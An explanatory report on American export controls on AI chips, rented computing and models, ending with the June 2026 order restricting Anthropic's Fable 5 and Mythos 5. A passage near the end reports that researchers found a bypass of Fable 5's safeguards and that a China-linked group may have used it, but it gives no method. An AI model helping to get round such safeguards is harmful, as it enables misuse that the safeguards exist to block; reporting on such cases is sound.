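# Export controls on advanced AI and their effect on American innovation and employment

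## What an export control is and how the American system works

An export control is a legal rule that requires government permission before an item, or knowledge of it, can go to certain places, people or uses. The United States controls exports of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products with a military application. Since October 2022, the dual-use rules have covered the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence, chiefly to keep those chips from China. For a few weeks from June 12, 2026, the government also barred foreigners from two AI models made by the American company Anthropic. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

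The United States government hopes to gain time through these restrictions, since a rival that cannot buy the best chips should build weaker AI for its military and intelligence agencies. But American firms lose sales, along with money that might have gone into research or wages, and the buyers may find other suppliers. Firms also lose the help of foreign engineers who are not allowed to see their designs.

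Congress addressed both sides of that trade-off in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act's statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), allows controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary for national security or foreign policy. It treats American leadership in science and engineering as part of national security and requires the government to keep evaluating how controls affect that leadership. It also acknowledges that controls are generally less effective when the United States alone imposes them on items that foreign suppliers sell widely.

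### The law and the agency

An "item" under ECRA is a commodity, software or technology, and technology includes the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. American law continues to apply to an item after it leaves the country. Sending a server from Texas to Malaysia is an export. Sending it on from Malaysia to China is a reexport, and transferring it from one Malaysian company to another is an in-country transfer. Any of these can require a license, which is government permission for one transaction or a class of them.

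The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It is a small agency for the job. GAO, Congress's auditor, counted 585 funded positions there in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013. The State Department has separate rules for military weapons.

### When an exporter needs a license

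The answer depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives each entry on its Commerce Control List of controlled items a five-character classification number. The first digit indicates the field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter indicates the type of item (A for equipment, E for technology). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. In January 2025, the BIS *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, added a control on model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The rule classified weights as technology, under 4E091. An exporter who is unsure of a product's number can ask BIS, which has 14 calendar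 days to answer. A product that matches no entry usually ships without a license, unless one is required because of the buyer, the intended use or an embargo.

Foreign-made goods can fall under the same numbers. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, and an ordinary export rule would not cover them, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the foreign direct product rule. The EAR, as published by BIS, cover certain foreign products that are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose major components are themselves such products. A Taiwanese manufacturer may therefore need the U.S. government's permission to ship a chip to Shanghai, even if the chip has never been in the United States. The version of the rule for advanced chips applies to shipments to any country, and BIS kept that scope when it revised the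 chip rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The EAR sort destinations into lettered country groups. The most important group for AI is D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, and Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose. Macau is not in D:5, but the chip rules treat it the same way. Membership follows the State Department's decisions. After State changed its embargo rules in November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed Cambodia from D:5 in early 2026.

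A Chinese company could easily avoid a control based only on a chip's destination by opening a subsidiary in another country. Since November 2023, the license requirement for advanced chips has applied to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China, wherever they operate. The partial retreat from the Diffusion Rule left some doubt about this. BIS removed that doubt in guidance issued on May 31, 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes.

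The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also controls exports by recipient. Its Entity List names foreign parties that it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Listing imposes a license requirement, though people often describe it as a ban, and its effect depends on how BIS treats the applications. According to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for listed companies, most of them for the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei. From April to December 2025, the bureau granted 16. It has also added fewer entries to the list, with 142 in 2025 compared with 465 in 2023.

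In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a rule extending the restrictions on listed companies to their unlisted affiliates, but suspended it weeks later. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. Until then, as JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* explains, the restrictions generally bind only the named party, not its subsidiaries, though BIS warns exporters to look for signs that a subsidiary will pass the goods to its parent.

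Controls on end use depend on what the exporter knows. An item that could otherwise be sold freely to a buyer may need a license once the seller knows that it will serve, for example, a hostile military-intelligence service. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the same technique to rented computing in its remote-access rule of November 19, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule requires a license for chips bound for certain data centers that serve Chinese companies.

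A license exception is a standing permission in the EAR that lets an exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying for a license that would otherwise be required. The November 2026 rule kept one exception, for the manufacture of advanced chips, and removed several others that the Diffusion Rule had created.

### Deemed exports and is-informed letters

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's country, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer from China who has since become a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. Deemed exports include releases of source code, which programmers read and write, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. Foreign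 persons include engineers on work visas, but not American citizens, lawful permanent residents, or certain protected people such as refugees.

An is-informed letter is a letter from BIS telling one company that it now needs a license for a stated transaction, without a published rule. ECRA allows the Commerce Department to inform people of a license requirement "individually by specific notice". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which Commerce writes to American sellers of chips or chip-making equipment about particular customers that may be involved in weapons programs. The department keeps the letters private and often follows them with a public restriction. Commerce can act quickly by letter, but everyone except the recipient has to guess at the rule. The letter it sent to Anthropic on June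 12, 2026 took the same form but covered every foreign person in the world.

### Five things a control on AI can reach

An export control on AI can apply to five different things, and in early December 2026 the law treated them differently. Public argument tends to treat AI as a single export.

| What a control can reach | What it is | Did it need a license in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
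| Chips | Advanced processors and the servers that contain them | Yes, for China and a number of other countries, and for companies with headquarters in D:5 or Macau wherever they operate |
| Rented computing | Time on chips in someone else's data center | In part: chips need a license if they will supply large amounts of computing to companies from D:5 or Macau |
| Model weights | The file that holds what a model has learned | No requirement aimed at weights: BIS deleted number 4E091 in November 2026 |
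| Use of a running model | Questions and answers over a network, while the weights stay put | No: Commerce withdrew its June order to Anthropic |
| A person's knowledge | What an engineer learns from designs, source code and colleagues | Yes, where it is controlled technology or source code and the person's country requires a license |

Old BIS opinions explain some of this unevenness. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's alert, cites three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. They hold that a customer who uses software over a network, and receives no technology or source code, has not received an export. The remote-access rule avoids this problem by regulating the chip that goes into the data center. The June letter to Anthropic ran into it, because Commerce treated access to the model as the export. When Commerce Secretary Howard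 Lutnick withdrew the letter, he wrote that a license was "no longer required", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, and did not give up the claim that access can be an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill still pending in Congress that June, would give BIS express power over remote access.

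A control on one of the five leaves the others open. A Chinese firm that cannot buy chips may rent them. If it can do neither, it may still query an American model over the internet and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. An engineer who changes jobs also takes her knowledge with her, even if she copies no files.

### One application, from filing to decision

Suppose an American company wants to sell servers with advanced AI chips to a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor. The servers fall under 4A090. Since November 19, 2026, the license requirement has also covered Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS added because it thinks chips sent there are too likely to be diverted elsewhere. The seller must therefore apply for a license, though it would only have to report the sale if the buyer had an American parent company.

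The seller applies through SNAP-R, the online system of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS estimates that the form takes 29.7 minutes. Finding out who owns the data center and whether Chinese companies will be using it, which the seller must also do, takes longer. Under the bureau's *Procedures for processing license applications*, the government must resolve the case or refer it to the President within 90 calendar days after BIS registers the application.

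Licensing officers then examine the servers, their stated use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence about those parties. They can consult other departments. The State Department, for example, is concerned with items controlled for reasons of national security, missile technology or regional stability. If the departments disagree, interagency committees take up the dispute.

An applicant's chance of getting a license depends heavily on the review policy for the item and the destination. Under a presumption of denial, the application is refused unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, while case-by-case review has no default outcome. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case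 review. The change removed no license requirements, but it made approval a realistic prospect.

BIS can attach conditions to an approval and later suspend or revoke it. Officials may also visit the buyer. The bureau completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. Violations can lead to large fines. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which had exported chip-making equipment to a company on the Entity List.

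BIS reported that it processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, taking 62 days on average. A 43-day government shutdown slowed the work that year. The average was 60 days in 2024 and 38 days in 2023. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made the comparison with 2023 in a July 2026 letter, where she also cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

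Exporters describe much longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by CSIS, a Washington think tank, 56 percent of respondents put their average above 180 days and 33 percent above 300. These percentages are rough, because only 31 respondents gave substantive answers and the survey cannot separate sales to China from sales to allies. The official average of 62 days could still be correct, but it is a poor guide to how long a seller of AI chips will wait, because it covers every kind of item and leaves out applications until BIS finishes processing them.

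### Main steps since 2018

- August 13, 2018: The President signs ECRA, the legal basis for most BIS controls.
- October 7, 2022: BIS releases controls on advanced chips and on the equipment for making them.
- October 25, 2023: BIS publishes revised chip rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing for advanced chips and some model weights.
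- May 13, 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* records.
- June 12, 2026: Commerce orders Anthropic to keep foreign persons from two models; it lifts the order within weeks, as DW reported.
- November 19, 2026: The remote-access rule takes effect and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

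## The rules on AI chips and rented computing

### How a chip comes under control

A calculation from a chip's published specifications usually settles whether it falls under 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips. The main quantity is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these steps make up most of the computation in running a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets count each step as two operations. An exporter can therefore multiply the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. If the chip works in several formats, the highest result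 counts. Many data sheets also advertise a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but the formula uses the ordinary speed.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimeters. A data-center chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any one row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
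| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 up to 5.92 |

Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centers, such as gaming cards, come under control only if their TPP reaches 4,800.

Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second on 814 square millimeters of silicon. Its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 limit, and its density is 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4. It would need a license on either ground.

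Nvidia designed the H20 for China, using the same silicon with most of its computing capacity turned off. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Its density of 2.9 would put it in 3A090.b if its TPP were at least 2,400. The entry covers chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 only if their density is at least 3.2, so the H20 falls outside 3A090 altogether.

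The density test exists because a buyer can wire small chips together. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4,800. But each chip's density would still be 19.4, so it would still be controlled.

Neither measure accounts for memory. The H20 can move about 4,000 gigabytes per second between its memory and its processors, compared with 3,350 for the standard server version of the H100. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a language model writes an answer. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but the gap between the two chips is much smaller when they run a finished model, and this caused trouble in 2025.

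### From the first chip rule to the Diffusion Rule

The first controls, in October 2022, covered advanced chips bound for China and other goods destined for Chinese supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified them by citing China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", which uses civilian technology to serve the armed forces. That rule introduced the 4,800 figure but applied it only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, with a score of 4,992, met both conditions. Nvidia slowed the A100's connection to other chips, left its processor unchanged and sold it in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100 to make the H800.

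A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule. It dropped the test of connection speed and added one for performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also extended the license requirement beyond China to several dozen other countries, including the Gulf states, Vietnam and much of Central Asia, to keep chips from reaching China through them. Nvidia responded by designing the H20 to meet the new limits.

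The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much more ambitious. BIS extended the chip controls to the whole world, with exceptions that sorted countries into what people soon called three tiers:

- The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, among them Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy almost freely for use within the tier.
- Most other countries, including India, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland, were in the middle. Each had a ceiling of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, though data-center companies that passed a government review could build beyond it. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, did not count against the ceiling.
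- China and the other countries under an American arms embargo were at the bottom, with Macau, and BIS would presume to deny their applications.

Large American cloud companies could obtain a general authorization to build abroad, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

BIS abandoned the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. According to *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, the agency objected that the rule burdened industry, offended countries placed in the "second-tier" and "stifled American innovation". BIS promised a replacement and, in the meantime, published signs of diversion for sellers to watch for, such as a customer with no record of buying advanced chips before October 2022 or one that is evasive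 about its parent company. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law, because Huawei may have had them made with controlled American technology.

The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which created the doubt about Chinese companies operating outside China. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved the older license requirement for those companies to a different part of the regulations. Some could therefore argue that BIS had suspended it along with everything else there. BIS (2026) rejected that reading in its May 31 guidance, but let data centers that had received chips without the necessary license keep using them until further notice.

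### Reversals over the H20 and H200

Nvidia could sell the H20 without a license until April 2025, when the government told the company by letter that it needed one. The letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or its speed of connection to other chips. The government thus controlled the feature that TPP leaves out, but it did so by writing to the manufacturer, without changing the published thresholds.

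In July 2025 the administration reversed itself and told Nvidia it would grant the licenses. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's similar MI308 in China.

The legal basis for that arrangement was weak. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids charging a fee for considering a license application. The payment is hard to defend as voluntary, because a company that must pay to receive a license has little choice. The arrangement also fits poorly with the purpose of the controls. A 15 percent payment does not make chips that endanger national security any safer, and there is little apparent reason to require a license for chips that do not endanger it.

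President Trump went further on December 8, 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take a 25 percent share. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and so the same TPP of 15,832, but faster memory. Its TPP is more than six times that of the H20, whose sales the government had stopped eight months earlier.

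This time officials gave the payment a stronger legal basis. The January 2026 policy favors only shipments that leave from the United States after testing there. A presidential proclamation issued the same week put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the country. A chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer therefore comes to the United States for testing, the importer pays the tariff, and the chip then goes on to China. Because the government collects the money when the chip enters the country, the constitutional ban on export taxes does not apply.

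### What may go to China now

Every chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds still needs a license for export to China. Under the terms the Bureau of Industry and Security set in January 2026, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applications for chips at or above either limit face a presumption of denial.

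| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review of an application to export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X falls just within the limits, and the rule lists it and the H200 as examples. Any chip sold this way must also have been on the American market when the rule came out.

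Besides the chip's specifications, an applicant must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders and that production for China will not take factory capacity from chips of similar or better quality meant for users in the United States. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. For example, if Nvidia had supplied 400,000 H200s for use in the United States, it could send at most 200,000 to China and Macau.

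The buyer must also have physical security and screen its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips over a network. The applicant must list the remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must confirm that the chips match their description, though it may test only a sample.

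BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, which suggests a modest number of large transactions.

The January rule also leaves American policy stricter on a Chinese company's purchases for use in Malaysia than on its purchases for use at home. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for its own data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, while its application for a site in Shanghai would have better prospects. Officials may prefer exports from the United States to China because they can test the chips and collect the tariff on that route.

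These terms remained in place in early December 2026. Neither the summary of the November remote-access rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its changes includes a revision to them.

### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, American law mostly allowed Chinese companies to rent the chips they could not buy. The May 2025 guidance warned that supplying chips to a cloud company might require a license if the supplier knew the company would train models for Chinese customers, but only if the models were for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

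Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed its release, according to BIS (2026). It came out on November 16, as President Trump left for Asia to meet President Xi Jinping. Commerce Secretary Lutnick was then under pressure over reports that his department had overlooked smuggling, according to *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

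The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows that they will go into a data center that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by declining to ask. Sellers and data center operators must check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

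The regulation covers data centers "wherever located", and whether it applies depends on where the customer has its headquarters. A data center in Norway is covered if it rents enough chips to a company headquartered in Beijing, but not if all its customers are Norwegian. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the rule as covering data centers in countries under an American arms embargo.

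"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. Dividing by the TPP of one chip gives about 758 H100s or H200s, or about 333 of the newer B200s. A company running 758 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent of their theoretical 16-bit speed could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is roughly a quarter of the 10²⁵ operations above which European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The threshold therefore covers anyone renting computing on the scale of a frontier model, while smaller commercial work can stay below it.

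Data centers count as one if their network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across several connected buildings. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers, although training one model across them would be slower and harder.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a Thai company buys H100s under a license to serve local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese firm, whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must obtain a license. A foreign manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a larger product, because the EAR's usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of American content does not apply.

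BIS will review these applications case by case, so a Chinese customer's use of a foreign data center is not automatically forbidden. There is also an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos, posts or products that an app shows to each user. BIS considers them less of a security threat. But the same chips can also train a language model, so the exemption works as intended only if the operator knows what its customer is doing.

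### Whether renting a chip is now an export

The November rule regulates the chip that goes into a data center, so it does not classify remote access as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes BIS's old position on network access as greatly narrowed but not entirely overturned.

The EAR count a change in the use or user of an item within a foreign country as an in-country transfer. When the Thai company takes on its Chinese customer, the change of use can therefore count as a transfer, even though no chip moves and no new buyer takes possession. In this case the government comes close to licensing the rental itself, though its authority still comes from its control over the chip.

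The consequences are less clear for a data center that served Chinese customers before the rule. To continue, it must obtain a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". That wording puts the operator's future supply of chips at risk rather than imposing a fine for its current service. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. A court may have to decide how far a control on goods can govern a service that those goods provide.

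Because the rules apply to exports, they leave a large gap inside the United States, where moving a server from one state to another is not an export. *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to rent a large cluster in Virginia than in Johor.

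### Five more countries, and the factories

The new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is separate from the control on rental and applies no matter who the data center's customers are. For other destinations, BIS returned to the country list that applied before the Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and a lower standing in the American export system.

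The exemption for American-owned buyers in the five countries depends on monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Under the exemption, an American cloud company can equip a data center in Johor without waiting for BIS, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for a license. The exemption does not extend to the control on rental, so the American company would still need a license to supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

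The first effects went beyond what the rule requires. Nanos and colleagues, citing Korean press reports, write that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop all shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Some data-center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips.

The last substantive change concerns foundries, which are factories that make chips for other companies. A foundry works from a customer's design and may not know what the finished product can do. In 2024 investigators found silicon made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside Huawei's AI processors, after an intermediary had placed the order. In response, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and chip packagers to presume that an advanced processor chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant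 for data centers, unless they can show otherwise.

In an April notice, BIS (2026) lists three ways to overcome that presumption. The designer can be on the government's approved list, the designer can meet the criteria for an authorized designer, or an approved packaging company can handle the chip. The November rule closes some of these routes to designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are based. A designer in a country where AI chip imports require a U.S. license may now have more trouble getting even a modest processor made, because the foundry has fewer ways to show that the chip is harmless.

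### Deadlines

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, before any public comment, as ECRA permits. Four dates follow from it:

- **December 19, 2026:** The 30-day grace period ends for shipments that were already on their way and meet certain conditions.
- **January 19, 2027:** The public comment period closes. The 12 million TPP threshold and the treatment of connected data centers are likely subjects.
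- **February 17, 2027:** Data centers that already provided significant computing power to Chinese and other covered customers must have a license to continue. Johnson applies this 90-day period to pending chip sales, but it belongs to the data centers.
- **Monthly:** Reports fall due on chips sent to American-owned sites in the five countries.

BIS can still revise the rule in response to comments, though it does not have to.

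### Bills in Congress

Three bills would expand the controls. The Remote Access Security Act would make clear that BIS can regulate remote access, and would also let it write rules for Chinese customers of data centers in the United States. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval.

The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. If they did not, it would extend American controls to their companies. On December 4, 2026, Nanos and colleagues listed both this bill and the Remote Access Security Act as pending legislation.

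The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location and require exporters to report chips found somewhere other than their intended destination. Supporters want to be able to check where chips are after they are sold, because a license application records only where they are supposed to go. Critics, including Nvidia, worry that customers will not trust chips that send their location to a foreign government.

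All three bills will lapse if they do not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

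## The rules on AI models and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

### Early attempts to control AI software

Chip controls limit AI indirectly, by restricting the machines that train and run it. The United States has also tried to control the software itself, but has achieved much less.

ECRA requires the government to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security and that existing controls don't cover. On November 19, 2018, BIS asked the public in a notice how to define the emerging ones. The notice listed 14 fields, including biotechnology, robotics and hypersonics. Its examples in the artificial intelligence field included neural networks, computer vision, speech processing, natural language processing and AI chips.

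Technology companies, trade associations and universities objected that the categories were far too broad. A control on natural language processing could have covered spam filters and phone dictation. Researchers had already published much of the underlying work, which put it outside the EAR, and foreign companies sold similar products. Many respondents asked BIS to choose narrowly defined technologies with a clear military use and control them together with allies.

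BIS never turned the AI entry into a general control. But in January 2020 it restricted one kind of AI software, which trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and similar images, by requiring a license to export it anywhere except Canada. It put the software in 0Y521, a temporary category for items that no existing entry covers.

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted models by the amount of computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. About 32,500 H100 chips could perform that many in 90 days at 40 percent of their theoretical 16-bit speed. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), a developer needed a license to send the weights of a closed model (one whose weights are kept private) above that threshold to any country. But companies based in the rule's top tier of countries could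 receive weights without a license if they stored them securely. BIS would by default deny applications for companies based elsewhere. The rule also covered weights that a foreign developer produced on controlled chips.

BIS excluded open models because a license requirement can do little to restrict a file that anyone can download. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so the control would have loosened as open models improved.

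Another exemption let companies based in top-tier countries share controlled weights with foreign nationals who were their permanent, regular employees, so an American AI company could have kept its foreign engineers at work without applying for a license.

The weights control never took practical effect, because BIS abandoned the whole rule in May 2025. The entry for weights was still in the regulations in June 2026, but it was not being enforced. When the government acted against a particular model that month, it used other powers.

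### The release, the letter and the shutdown

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary process in which developers would show their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out. Spencer Fane, a law firm, later represented an Anthropic customer against the government.

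On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for partners who defend computer systems.

On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that his researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, could not establish whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

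On June 12, after several calls between Anthropic and senior officials, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license to export either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

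Anthropic and most news reports described the order as a ban on "foreign nationals". The letter used the narrower term "foreign person", under which an Anthropic engineer with a green card could have kept using the models but a colleague on a work visa could not.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check any user's status in real time. That evening it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, and left its older models running. Business customers could not easily separate foreign users from American ones on its behalf. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many companies build a model into their own software, which passes along requests from all their employees, so a foreign employee could use the model without ever logging in to it.

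According to Nolan, this was the first time the United States had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave the government's version on June 13. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the bypass, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the government then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

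A senior official was harsher in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that the company brushed concerns aside and claimed on the day that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. Several people told the outlet that the government had warned Anthropic beforehand that this release would be the first test of the June 2 executive order. Other officials described the letter as a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate.

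Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

Anthropic published its account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), on the night of the shutdown. The company complained that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the bypass as narrow and said other public models could already do what the report had demonstrated. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test the safeguards before the release. Anthropic believed that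 no developer could make safeguards perfect, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading companies.

People close to Anthropic also dispute the story of the calls. They told Fox Business that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that they never refused to fix anything. They said officials gave no details in the initial call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

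Anthropic complained that the June order came without a process set by statute and open to scrutiny, but it did not object to the government having such a power. Amodei, its chief executive, had argued in an essay earlier that month that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable.

Nobody outside the calls can determine who refused what. There is more evidence about how serious the bypass was, and most of it favors Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic later ran the reported tests on several weaker models, including a Chinese one, and published results showing that they could do the same things. It also reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the original and revised safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic had a great deal at stake, and the government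 has not published the evaluation that Kessler described, so outsiders have seen only Anthropic's tests.

The news site Semafor also reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not learn what evidence they had, and Anthropic denied that officials had ever raised the suspicion. If true, the report would help explain the officials' haste.

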